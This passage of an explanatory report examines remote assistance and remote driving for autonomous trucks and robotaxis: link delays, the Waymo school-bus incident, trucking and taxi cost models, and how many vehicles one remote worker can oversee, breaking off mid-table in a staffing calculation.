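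A company could assign one remote driver to watch each truck for the whole trip. That driver would have as much trouble staying attentive as an onboard operator and would react later because of the delay in the connection, and the arrangement would save little labor. A remote worker is not a realistic safeguard against a sudden hazard at highway speed. At 30 mph a vehicle needs less distance to stop, but there is also less warning when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car.

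Steering can take longer than braking. On the Luxembourg car, the wheels sometimes lagged the steering command by up to 750 milliseconds. With the video delay, nearly a second could pass before a correction took effect, even if the driver reacted instantly. A truck drifting sideways at 6 feet per second would move almost half a lane in that time. Testouri and colleagues considered their system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour (about 12 mph).

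### Experiments with remote drivers

Delay can make remote steering inaccurate even at walking pace. In an experiment reported in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a remote operator changed lanes at 1.2 metres per second on a banked road with a delay of 500 milliseconds. Without software assistance, the inner wheel ended up an average of 15 centimetres over the lane border, though this figure comes from only three trials. The vehicle stayed controllable with the assistance system that the paper proposes.

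Remote drivers seem to cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that varies a lot, according to earlier work cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). A driver can learn to turn the wheel a little early to offset a steady delay, but can't prepare for one that keeps changing. In the Luxembourg clock test, the longest video delays were about twice the shortest, though measurement error may explain some of that spread. The average delay is therefore a poor guide to whether a link is good enough for steering.

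The most realistic evidence comes from public roads in Las Vegas, where the company Vay runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) covers 14,292 kilometres driven remotely by 25 trainees between August 2023 and December 2024. Each car had a safety driver aboard, and the trainees drove in daylight and dry weather on roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph. The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of something the trainee did or failed to do, about once every 78 kilometres (49 miles).

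Most of these mistakes were minor. In 104 cases the trainee would have broken a minor traffic rule or made another road user react, but without an emergency maneuver. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the car. Interventions became much less frequent over a trainee's first 400 kilometres and then leveled off. The study had no comparison group driving from inside the car, so it can't separate mistakes caused by driving remotely from ordinary bad driving. Hans works for Vay, which has an interest in showing that remote driving can be learned.

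The trainees' difficulties suggest that they missed the physical feel of the car. Of 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire, 11 named braking as a challenge, largely because they could not feel the car slowing and found distance and speed hard to judge on a screen. Records of 558 episodes of harsh braking also suggest this, since drivers who braked late for a stop sign or red light had usually been going faster than 12 mph. Vay sends traffic noise to the driver's headphones and displays the forces of braking and turning on the screen. One experienced driver compensated for not feeling the brakes by lining up a stopping-distance marker with the stop line.

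A remote driver who connects to a stopped car faces another delay, because they must first work out where it is, what it was trying to do and which object is causing the trouble. Waymo puts the average time from a request to an answer at "a matter of seconds," including transmission. That average presumably includes both simple questions, such as whether the cabin is clean, and complicated street scenes, so the hard cases may take much longer.

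Experiments on the design of remote workstations provide little evidence about a full working day. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested 23 fairly young participants, who guided vehicles past a single set of roadworks with no simulated delay. It treated its results as a best case and called for studies of prolonged exposure. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people, mostly university students, drove a full-size vehicle around an obstacle course in sessions of about 45 minutes.

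Actual shifts are much longer. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, while Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours actively working. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. A 12-hour shift is easier to defend for someone who answers occasional questions than for someone who watches the road, though a tired person can still misread a picture on a night shift.

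### What companies say their remote staff do

Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in two Philippine cities. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas.

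Waymo's agents have tasks that range from checking for passengers or litter to suggesting a path around an obstacle. After each answer, they return to a pool and wait for a request from another car. According to McNamara, the cars resolve the vast majority of their own questions before an agent replies.

A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries. A person in the car could also have got out to help the student.

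Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool with which a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla gives its remote staff more authority than Aurora and Zoox, which allow only advice. Tesla's staff can nudge a car forward or backward, unlock its doors, reboot its systems or change its destination, and they can drive it when everything else has failed. Markey did not write to Kodiak, so the companies' replies to him don't cover its trucks.

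The delay figures below come from Waymo's letter and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that drew on the replies and follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Can remote staff drive? | Where they work | One-way link delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
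| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | No | Coppell, Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |

Markey's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a comparable limit for remote advice. Waymo (2026) compares its delay to the blink of an eye. A delay that short matters little when a worker is advising a stopped car, because the worker needs far longer to look at the scene.

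### When the remote worker is wrong

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No," and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

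Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan. The bus was still displaying its signals when the car moved off, so it seems more likely that the agent misread the picture than that the picture was delayed, though the investigators have not determined the cause.

The companies' main protection against bad advice is that the ADS can reject it. This works best when the vehicle can check the advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. In Austin, the car had requested help because its own assessment of the bus was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the advice. Waiting until a second agent agreed or the bus had driven away might have been safer.

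Austin's school district has reported several incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, though remote advice may not have played a part in all of them. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

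Remote drivers also make mistakes. Before the Houston crash, one had driven a Tesla over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another had hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla had reported five such crashes by October 2026, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote worker took control, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

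The data come from crash reports, which leave out remote takeovers that went well, so every takeover in them ended in a collision, as Lambert points out. Tesla does not publish the total number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The reported speeds are more useful for judging the cause. At 9 mph, a link delay like the one in Luxembourg adds less than a metre of travel, so a poor view or a misjudged distance probably contributed more than the delay.

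### Dependence or advice

Markey's office sees remote assistance as a sign that these vehicles are less autonomous than their makers claim. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. The office also argues that if a vehicle pulls over when it loses contact with remote staff, it must rely on that contact to get through difficult situations.

The companies reply that their vehicles drive safely without help and use remote staff for extra context. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed Waymo's program in 2025 and, according to Waymo, found that it followed industry best practice for remote assistance. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This shows that its cars now get stuck for different reasons, but not that they need help less often.

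Both sides are partly right, because a vehicle can need people to finish a trip without needing them to avoid a crash. A Level 4 vehicle is supposed to pull over if it loses contact, so doing so is weak evidence that it is unsafe on its own and stronger evidence that the service would not run smoothly without remote staff. The Austin case counts against the companies' broader assurances, because the car had stopped correctly before a person's answer sent it past the bus.

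The number of requests per mile would show how much the service depends on people, and the share of wrong answers that vehicles act on would show how well they reject bad advice. Waymo already tracks its requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, but it treats the figures as trade secrets.

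## What trucking saves by removing the driver

A trucking company that replaces its drivers with an ADS and a small remote staff saves money because it no longer pays a driver for every mile and can keep its trucks moving during hours when the law would make a driver rest. But the developer charges for the ADS, so the trucking company and its customers may not receive much of the saving.

### The cost of a truck-mile

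The standard American figures come from the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the industry's own research organization, which surveys trucking companies every year about their costs. The breakdown below comes from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) and FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026).

| Cost in 2025 | Dollars per mile | Share |
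|---|---|---|
| Driver wages | 0.818 | 35% |
| Driver benefits | 0.210 | 9% |
| Fuel | 0.482 | 21% |
| Truck | 0.283 | 12% |
| Trailer | 0.121 | 5% |
| Repairs and maintenance | 0.215 | 9% |
| Insurance premiums | 0.106 | 5% |
| Tires, tolls and permits | 0.101 | 4% |
| Total | 2.336 | 100% |

The driver accounts for 44% of the total cost, more than the fuel, truck and trailer combined. At the average of 85,991 miles a year, the driver costs about $88,400 a year per truck. *Trucking 101* (Murray, 2025) gives ATRI's wage figure for 2019 as 55.4 cents a mile, so wages per mile rose by nearly half in six years.

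Many trucking companies have almost no profit to absorb rising costs. ATRI (2026) reports that operating margins in 2025 were below 1% in the truckload sector, where a company fills a whole trailer for one customer. At such margins, saving even five cents a mile would be a large improvement.

### A 1,000-mile run

Under federal hours-of-service rules, a freight driver may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window and must then take 10 hours off, according to FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*. Drivers must also take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving. They may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight, although 34 consecutive hours off duty resets the count.

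Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is slightly over 1,000 miles. The company's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) says this "far exceeds" what the rules allow a traditional driver. A truck averaging 60 miles per hour would take nearly 17 hours to cover 1,000 miles, even without waiting for fuel or traffic.

On a 1,000-mile trip at 60 mph, a lone driver covers 480 miles in eight hours, takes the required half-hour break, and drives another 180 miles before reaching the 11-hour driving limit. After 10 hours of rest, the remaining 340 miles take 5 hours and 40 minutes. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) lets drivers split the rest into two periods, with at least seven hours in the sleeper berth, but the two must still add up to 10 hours.

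Two drivers can take turns, with one sleeping in the berth while the other drives. If each takes two stints of a little over four hours, neither reaches a limit and the truck never has to stop for rest. A driverless truck doesn't have to either. At the fleet average of 7.43 miles per gallon reported in Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high* (2026), it would burn about 135 gallons on the trip, which a long-haul tractor can usually carry in its tanks.

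| Crew | Time moving | Required stops | Total trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | 16.7 hours | 10.5 hours | 27.2 hours |
| Two drivers | 16.7 hours | None | 16.7 hours |
| No driver | 16.7 hours | None | 16.7 hours |

A driverless truck takes 39% less time than a lone driver to complete the trip, but no less time than a two-driver team. Trucking companies can already get this speed for urgent freight by paying a second driver, so the driverless truck's advantage over a team is that it saves both drivers' wages.

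### More miles from the same truck

A truck that doesn't stop for rest can cover more miles in a year, which spreads its purchase cost more thinly. ATRI's figures imply that a truck and its trailers cost about $34,700 a year. If that amount stayed fixed, the cost per mile would fall as follows:

| Miles per year | Truck and trailer cost per mile |
|---|---|
| 85,991 (2025 average) | $0.404 |
| 125,000 | $0.278 |
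| 172,000 (double the average) | $0.202 |
| 225,000 (Aurora's claim) | $0.154 |

The last row comes from Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The company said its trucks for the freight carrier Werner were averaging more than 4,000 miles a week, which it converted to an annual rate of more than 225,000. Aurora (2025) earlier told investors that its busiest truck covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month. These are company claims about a handful of trucks, probably on routes with plenty of freight.

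The rest rules explain only part of the gap between those trucks and an ordinary one. At 60 miles per hour, the average truck would cover its annual mileage in about 1,430 hours, or less than 28 hours a week, which is far less than a driver could legally drive. The average includes local trucks that go home at night, and long-haul trucks also spend time waiting to load and unload. In 2025 many had no freight to carry. An ADS doesn't make a warehouse unload faster or find a customer for the return trip, so an owner who buys driverless trucks and changes nothing else may get much less than double the mileage.

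Treating the whole equipment cost as fixed also overstates the driverless truck's savings, because trucks wear out with use as well as age. Aurora designed its second-generation hardware to last a million miles, which a truck covering 225,000 miles a year would reach in about four and a half years. If half the equipment cost reflects wear, doubling the mileage saves about 10 cents a mile instead of 20. A truck that hauls twice as many loads may also need more trailers. Truckload companies already own about three for every truck, according to ATRI, partly so that one can be loaded while the truck pulls another.

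### Three trucks compared

These costs can go into one formula for the cost per mile:

*C = D + F/M + R + A + S*

Here *D* is the cost of the driver or onboard operator per mile, *F* is the yearly cost of the truck and trailer, and *M* is the miles driven in a year. *R* is the running cost per mile, which covers fuel, repairs, insurance, tires, tolls and permits. *A* is the fee per mile for the ADS, and *S* is the cost per mile of remote and roadside staff.

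The figures for a conventional truck all come from ATRI, including the running cost of $0.904 a mile. For the ADS fee, the calculation uses Aurora's subscription target of at least $0.85 a mile, reported in CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Subscribers buy and run their own trucks and pay Aurora for the driving. The five cents a mile for remote and roadside staff is an assumption. It would pay for one worker at $45 an hour for every 15 moving trucks, though the subscription may already include some of that work.

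| Truck | Miles per year | Driver or operator | Truck and trailer | Running cost | ADS fee | Remote staff | Total per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 85,991 | $1.028 | $0.404 | $0.904 | – | – | $2.336 |
| Driverless, usual mileage | 85,991 | – | $0.404 | $0.904 | $0.85 | $0.05 | $2.208 |
| Driverless, double mileage | 172,000 | – | $0.202 | $0.904 | $0.85 | $0.05 | $2.006 |
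| Automated, with an onboard operator | 85,991 | $1.028 | $0.404 | $0.904 | $0.85 | – | $3.186 |

The driverless truck saves its owner about 13 cents a mile, or 5%, at the usual mileage and 33 cents, or 14%, at double that. Driving 225,000 miles a year would cut the total cost per mile by only another five cents. The calculation leaves out the extra price of a truck with backup steering and brakes, which would reduce these savings.

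The automated truck with an operator costs 36% more than a conventional one because its owner pays for both the operator and the ADS. The operator in this example has to stay awake in the driver's seat and follow ordinary hours-of-service rules, so the truck runs no more miles than a conventional one. Even a free ADS would save nothing in this calculation, though an ADS might pay for itself if it prevented crashes or saved fuel.

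The developer probably sets the ADS fee with the driver's wage in mind. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* (2026) compares the $0.85 fee with roughly $1.00 for a human driver. Before the fee, removing the driver saves 98 cents a mile at the usual mileage, or 42% of the total cost. Aurora would take most of that saving, at least until competition pushed the fee down.

### Company claims and independent estimates

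Aurora expects 200 driverless trucks to bring in revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, or $400,000 per truck. This figure is for its current service, in which Aurora runs the trucks itself and aims to charge more than $2 a mile for the whole haul. At exactly $2, each truck would have to cover 200,000 paid miles a year. The forecast therefore already depends on more than twice the average truck's mileage.

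Aurora has not yet shown that it can deliver freight profitably at that price. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned $1 million in revenue and spent $6 million providing the service, excluding research and overheads. Revenue doubled in the second quarter, but the company lost $270 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). These losses don't show that a large fleet would also lose money, because a small fleet has high costs per truck and Aurora says its new hardware costs half as much to build as the old.

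The reported fuel savings are harder to accept. Machine Herald (2026), an automatically written news site, repeats the claim that Aurora's trucks use about 15% less fuel and save customers 15 to 16 cents a mile. But 15% of ATRI's fuel cost is only about seven cents a mile. Saving 15 to 16 cents would require diesel to cost around $7.70 a gallon, more than twice what the average truck paid in 2025. Smoother driving may well save fuel, but seven cents a mile is a more plausible estimate at 2025 prices.

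In a 2020 analysis of driverless trucks in Sweden, Albin Engholm, Anna Pernestål and Ida Kristoffersson found that most of the saving came from removing the driver. Researchers at Georgia Tech used orders from the logistics company Ryder to model transfer hubs, yards beside the highway where a driverless truck hands its trailer to a local truck with a driver. They estimated savings of roughly a third, but they assumed that an automated mile would be much cheaper than a conventional one, so their result is better evidence of how well hubs work than of what automation will cost. On ATRI's figures, a truck with double the usual mileage could save a third only if the ADS fee fell to about 40 cents.

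Hubs let a driverless truck avoid city streets, but each transfer takes labor and time. As an invented example, suppose people drive the first and last 25 miles, each of the two transfers costs $75, and the driverless truck saves 33 cents a mile between the hubs. On a 1,000-mile trip, the company saves about $310 on the highway, or about $160 after paying for the transfers. On the roughly 240 miles between Dallas and Houston, it saves only about $60, which is less than the transfers cost. A trip would have to be about 500 miles long to break even.

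Aurora hopes to avoid many of these transfers by driving directly between its customers' facilities. It expected such trips to bring in most of its 2026 revenue. Avoiding transfers would make shorter routes more attractive, but the trucks would also have to drive on local streets and through freight yards, where they are more likely to need help.

### Letting the operator sleep

A requirement for an onboard operator would add less time to long trips if that person could rest while the ADS drives. On the 1,000-mile run, the operator could sit at the wheel for the first 11 hours and sleep for the last 5.7. The trip would take 16.7 hours, the same as for a driverless truck, instead of 27.2.

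If the operator still costs $88,400 a year but the truck covers twice the usual distance, the operator costs about 51 cents a mile and the truck and trailer cost 20 cents. Remote staff are still needed while the operator sleeps. With Aurora's fee, the total is $2.52 a mile, which is 67 cents less than with an operator who has to stay awake but 18 cents more than a conventional truck.

Before the ADS fee, a driverless truck with double the usual mileage saves $1.18 a mile compared with a conventional one, while a truck with a resting operator saves 67 cents. Allowing the operator to rest would therefore restore a little over half of the driverless saving. A trucking company using resting operators would save money if the ADS fee were below 67 cents a mile.

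This assumes that the operator accepts the same annual pay for living aboard a truck that moves about 55 hours a week, twice as long as the average truck. Many drivers would want more money, and the company would need someone to fill in while they were home. If the company paid the usual rate per mile instead, the total would rise to $3.03 and the benefit of letting the operator rest would shrink from 67 cents a mile to about 15.

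Existing rules only partly support this arrangement. Team drivers already rest in the sleeper berth of a moving truck. According to an earlier FMCSA summary, up to two hours in the passenger seat also did not count as on-duty time if the driver spent them immediately before or after eight hours in the berth. But in a team, the other driver is awake at the wheel. Federal rules count time at the controls of a moving truck as driving time, so a lone operator would have to leave the driver's seat to rest.

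A sleeping operator cannot catch a failure within seconds. If lawmakers allowed operators to sleep, they would be relying on the ADS to handle emergencies alone for much of the trip. The operator would be there mainly to change the plan when the truck gets stuck or to deal with a flat tire. A company can send someone out for that work instead of paying a person to ride along on every trip.

### Aurora's observer

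On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced a regular driverless service between Dallas and Houston, with an observer in the back seat on some trips. About two weeks later, it moved the observer to the driver's seat because Paccar was concerned about prototype parts, as Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025).

Reports differed on the observer's role. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) said the observer could intervene if needed. FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver’s seat for driverless hauls* quoted Urmson saying the observer "will not operate the vehicle." Both could be true if Aurora expected the observer to intervene only in an emergency. Urmson said testing had shown that the truck could drive safely without anyone there.

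The busiest truck covered 18,000 miles in one month during this period, so a truck can cover a lot of miles with someone aboard. Aurora presumably changed observers between trips. A trucking company could rotate operators too, but it would then pay someone for every mile and save only on the truck and trailer.

On July 22, 2026, Aurora introduced its second-generation trucks, which are built by the truck maker International and designed to run without an observer. On longer routes, a roadside specialist may sit in the back, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Aurora says the specialist is there to help with problems such as a blown tire, not to monitor the driving. On trips without a specialist, Aurora sends someone out when the truck needs hands-on help.

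A week later, Urmson said that 25 trucks were operating, only a handful of them the new model. At about the same time, Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said his company did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet. A truck maker can thus require its customers to keep someone on board even where the law doesn't. Aurora avoided Paccar's requirement by changing suppliers.

### The disputed driver shortage

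Supporters of driverless trucks often argue that the trucks will fill jobs that too few people are available to do. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, has warned of a driver shortage for years and put it at a record 80,000 drivers in 2021. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents many drivers who own their trucks, replies that there are plenty of qualified people but that low pay and poor conditions make them leave.

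In a 2019 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco concluded that the labor market for truck drivers worked about as well as that for other blue-collar jobs, and that higher pay should attract more drivers over time. However, turnover at large long-distance truckload companies averaged 94% a year between 1995 and 2017, so a company with 100 drivers replaced about 94 a year. These companies could evidently recruit drivers but not keep them, though many of those who left moved to another trucking company.

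Recent figures don't suggest a general shortage either. FleetOwner reports that driver wages rose 2.5% in 2025 while prices rose 2.7%, the second year in a row that pay fell behind inflation. Employers short of drivers would normally raise pay faster. ATRI says that employment in long-distance trucking was still well below its pre-pandemic level, and it links the slow wage growth partly to weaker competition for workers. Trucking companies left about 10% of their trucks without drivers in 2025, but many of those were parked because there was too little freight.

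The market may be tightening. Freight rates rose in early 2026, mostly because companies had cut the number of trucks, and executives at J.B. Hunt, Schneider and Werner said they were preparing to pay drivers more. ATRI still expected wages to stay fairly stable. A general surplus of drivers can also hide shortages in parts of the market, particularly on long routes that keep drivers away from home for weeks. Richard Stocking, who runs the trucking company Hirschbach, said in Aurora's letter to shareholders that automated trucks would take "the lengthier, less desirable routes" and give his drivers more flexibility.

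Better pay would probably keep more drivers on those routes, but it would also strengthen the financial case for replacing them. A 10% raise adds about eight cents a mile to the cost of a truck with a driver. At the usual mileage and Aurora's target fee, a driverless truck would then save 21 cents a mile instead of 13.

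## What shared fleets save, and how many vehicles one person can oversee

A truck driver costs about $1.03 a mile with benefits, while a taxi driver costs about $1.39 a mile in wages alone, mainly because a taxi covers far fewer miles per hour. Removing the driver should therefore save a taxi company more per mile than a trucking company. But a robotaxi company still has to pay remote staff, and the cost they add to each fare depends on how many cars one worker can oversee.

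### What a mile costs

The taxi figure comes from *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), which divides a wage of $16.67 an hour by 12 miles. Owning and running a new car adds $0.82 a mile, and regulatory costs bring the total to about $3. The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race* reported in late 2025 that drivers account for 50% to 70% of the cost of ride-hailing. It also gives estimates by the consultancy BCG for ride-hailing, private cars and robotaxis.

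| Service | Cost per mile | Driver's part |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | About $3 | $1.39, or 46% |
| Ride-hail trip | $2–3 | 50–70%, or roughly $1.00–2.10 |
| Private car | $0.82–1.00 | None, because the owner drives unpaid |
| Robotaxi in 2025 | $7–9 | None, but remote staff add to the cost |

Actual fares are close to the ride-hail estimate. *Like Uber or Like Buses?* (2026), a study of air taxis, reports average Uber fares for trips to Los Angeles airport, including $3.01 a mile from downtown and $1.92 and $3.90 on two other routes.

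Nobody outside the companies knows what a robotaxi mile costs, and estimates vary widely. *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts Waymo at about $1.40 a mile and Tesla at about $0.81, both a small fraction of BCG's figure. BCG probably spread the cost of an expensive young fleet over few rides, while Sacra's estimates look more like the cost of running a large, busy fleet. McKinsey, another consultancy, told The Economist that getting the cost below $2 a mile would take a decade.

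A German estimate suggests that driverless services could cost much less per kilometre as they grow and mature. P3's *Producing the Autonomous Vehicle Kilometer*, also from a consultancy, puts the cost at about €2.50 per kilometre for an early commercial service and €1.40 for a large, mature one, compared with €1.40 to €1.50 for an ordinary taxi. P3 attributes part of the fall to more efficient remote supervision.

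### Two early estimates

Researchers reached very different conclusions about the cost of driverless services before any company ran a large one. *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services* (Bösch, Becker and colleagues, 2018) added up the costs of each type of vehicle in Switzerland, from purchase and insurance to fuel and parking. It estimated that an automated taxi would cost about $0.58 a mile, according to *Impact of vehicle automation and electric propulsion on production costs* (Becker, Becker and colleagues, 2020), which applied the same method to 17 cities. The later paper estimated that automation and electric propulsion together would cut the cost of a taxi in San Francisco by 77%. The driver's share of conventional taxi costs ranged from 43% in Jakarta to 87% in Zurich, so rich cities had the most to gain from automation.

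Even so, Bösch and colleagues doubted that shared fleets would replace private cars, partly because of cleaning. A taxi driver can tidy the car between fares, but a driverless car has to travel to a depot, and passengers may be messier when nobody is watching. People who already own a car also pay little extra for each trip, so many would probably keep driving it.

These low estimates depend on generous assumptions. Becker and colleagues assumed mass-market prices for sensors and a well-established, efficient service. Their breakdown of taxi costs does not list remote supervision as a separate item.

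In *Autonomous taxis & public health* (2020), Ashley Nunes, who co-wrote the 2018 *Nature* commentary, and Kristen Hernandez included supervision and came to a much less favorable result. They used data on San Francisco's existing taxis, which had a passenger aboard only 52% of the time. A company has to recover the cost of empty miles from paid ones, so a car that costs 60 cents a mile to run at 52% utilization costs about $1.15 per paid mile. They found that robotaxis would match the cost of owning a car only if they had passengers aboard 100% of the time and operators accepted 37% less profit per mile.

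Niedermeyer (2019), in *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis*, lists the inputs to an early version of the MIT paper. They included $250,000 for a medallion, the city license a San Francisco taxi needs, and $211,662 a year for remote oversight, or about $24 an hour around the clock. The resulting estimate was $1.58 to $6.01 a mile for robotaxis, compared with $0.72 for owning a car.

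A follow-up study allows a closer look at the oversight cost. Nunes, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the energy impact of electric, autonomous taxis*, calculated fares of $2.24 a mile at a "low" level of technological maturity and $1.42 at a "high" one. Their maturity scale runs from 5 to 50, and the fares fit a simple formula almost exactly:

*fare = $1.33 + $4.50/n*

Here *n* is the position on the scale, so it appears to be the number of cars per overseer. With one car per overseer, the formula gives $5.83, close to the top of the earlier range. Increasing *n* from 5 to 10 cuts the fare by 45 cents, while increasing it from 45 to 50 cuts it by only one cent.

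### What has changed since

Some of these assumptions now look too pessimistic. Waymo operates in California under state permits and doesn't buy taxi medallions. Based on the sensitivity tests by Nunes and colleagues, the medallion accounts for about 30 cents of their fare. Without it, their lowest fare drops from $1.42 to about $1.12, still more than the $0.95 they calculated for a private car. Waymo also has about 70 remote agents for just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, which reaches the favorable end of their range for oversight.

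The cars cost far more than the researchers assumed. Niedermeyer reported that Nunes and Hernandez put the capital cost of an autonomous vehicle at $15,000 in the early version of their paper and admitted that this was "unrealistically low." The Economist cites estimates of $130,000 to $200,000 for the Waymo cars in service in 2025. If such a car lasts 250,000 miles and carries a passenger for 52% of them, it costs $1.00 to $1.54 per paid mile, whereas Nunes and colleagues allowed only about seven cents for financing. Substituting the higher figures raises the fare to about $2.05 to $2.60, which is competitive with ride-hailing but at least twice the cost of a private car.

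Cheaper hardware could lower the fare considerably. In late 2025 Waymo began testing a more modest Hyundai with fewer sensors, and American lidar units (laser sensors) that once cost $100,000 were selling for little more than $1,000. A $60,000 robotaxi would cut the fare in this calculation to about $1.50. That still includes 52 cents of profit per paid mile, although every robotaxi service was losing money when The Economist wrote.

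Empty miles are still a problem. Hubbard reported in 2026 that they were accumulating in California even as Waymo's ridership set a record. Nunes and colleagues estimated that utilization would have to rise from 52% to 78% for their cheapest robotaxi to match the cost of a private car, which is difficult when most people travel at the same times of day. So the cost of oversight, which made up most of the fare in the worst 2019 case, is now a minor obstacle compared with the price of the cars and the distance they drive empty.

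### The cost of oversight per mile

The cost of remote staff per paid mile is

*S = w / (n × m)*

where *w* is the cost of one worker per hour, *n* is the oversight ratio and *m* is the number of paid miles each car covers in an hour. A car that averages 20 miles per hour and has a passenger for half of its miles covers 10 paid miles an hour.

That is a plausible figure for a busy service. Waymo provides 51,000 rides a day in California, and Bloomberg estimated that it has roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which works out to about 24 daily rides per car. If the average ride is five miles, each car covers about 120 paid miles a day, or 10 an hour over a 12-hour day. Staffing the service around the clock for the same number of rides would halve *m* and double the cost of oversight.

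The table uses the $45 an hour assumed earlier for remote trucking staff, as well as the $24 from Nunes and Hernandez.

| Cars per worker | Cost per paid mile at $45 an hour | At $24 an hour | Saving over the row above, at $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.50 | $2.40 | – |
| 3 | $1.50 | $0.80 | $3.00 |
| 10 | $0.45 | $0.24 | $1.05 |
| 40 | $0.11 | $0.06 | $0.34 |

Oversight costs more than the ride-hail driver it replaces if each car needs its own worker. The $45 has to cover benefits, equipment and supervision, while most ride-hail drivers are contractors who pay their own expenses. Putting an operator in every robotaxi would cost about as much.

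Beyond 10 cars per worker, there is much less left to save. Going from 10 cars per worker to 11 saves four cents a mile, and going from 40 to 41 saves about a quarter of a cent. A company with 40 cars per worker would save only another 11 cents a mile by dismissing all its remote staff.

Oversight costs much less per mile for trucks because they cover more miles. A worker overseeing 15 trucks on the interstate adds five cents to the cost of each mile, while one overseeing 15 robotaxis adds 30 cents.

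If a regulator required one worker for every three cars, it would cost $1.39 a mile more than having one for every 40, as much as the taxi driver's wage. The worker would answer requests sooner but still could not catch sudden failures, since nobody can watch three roads at once. A rule meant only to help stopped cars could allow far more cars per worker.

### How many cars one worker can serve

Remote assistants work much like call center staff. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies Erlang C, the formula call centers use to plan staffing, to show how a fleet could run short of remote assistants.

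Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The requests add up to 90,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 25 workers constantly busy. This is the load, *A*. A company with exactly 25 workers would fall behind, because requests bunch together at random and workers can't make up for the time they spent idle earlier. With more than 25, the probability that a request has to wait is

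*P = X / (T + X)*

*X = (Aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − A)*

*T = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!*

where *c* is the number of workers on duty. *X* represents the situations in which everyone is busy, and *T* those in which somebody is free.

| Workers on duty | Cars per worker | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 115 | 78% | 30 seconds |
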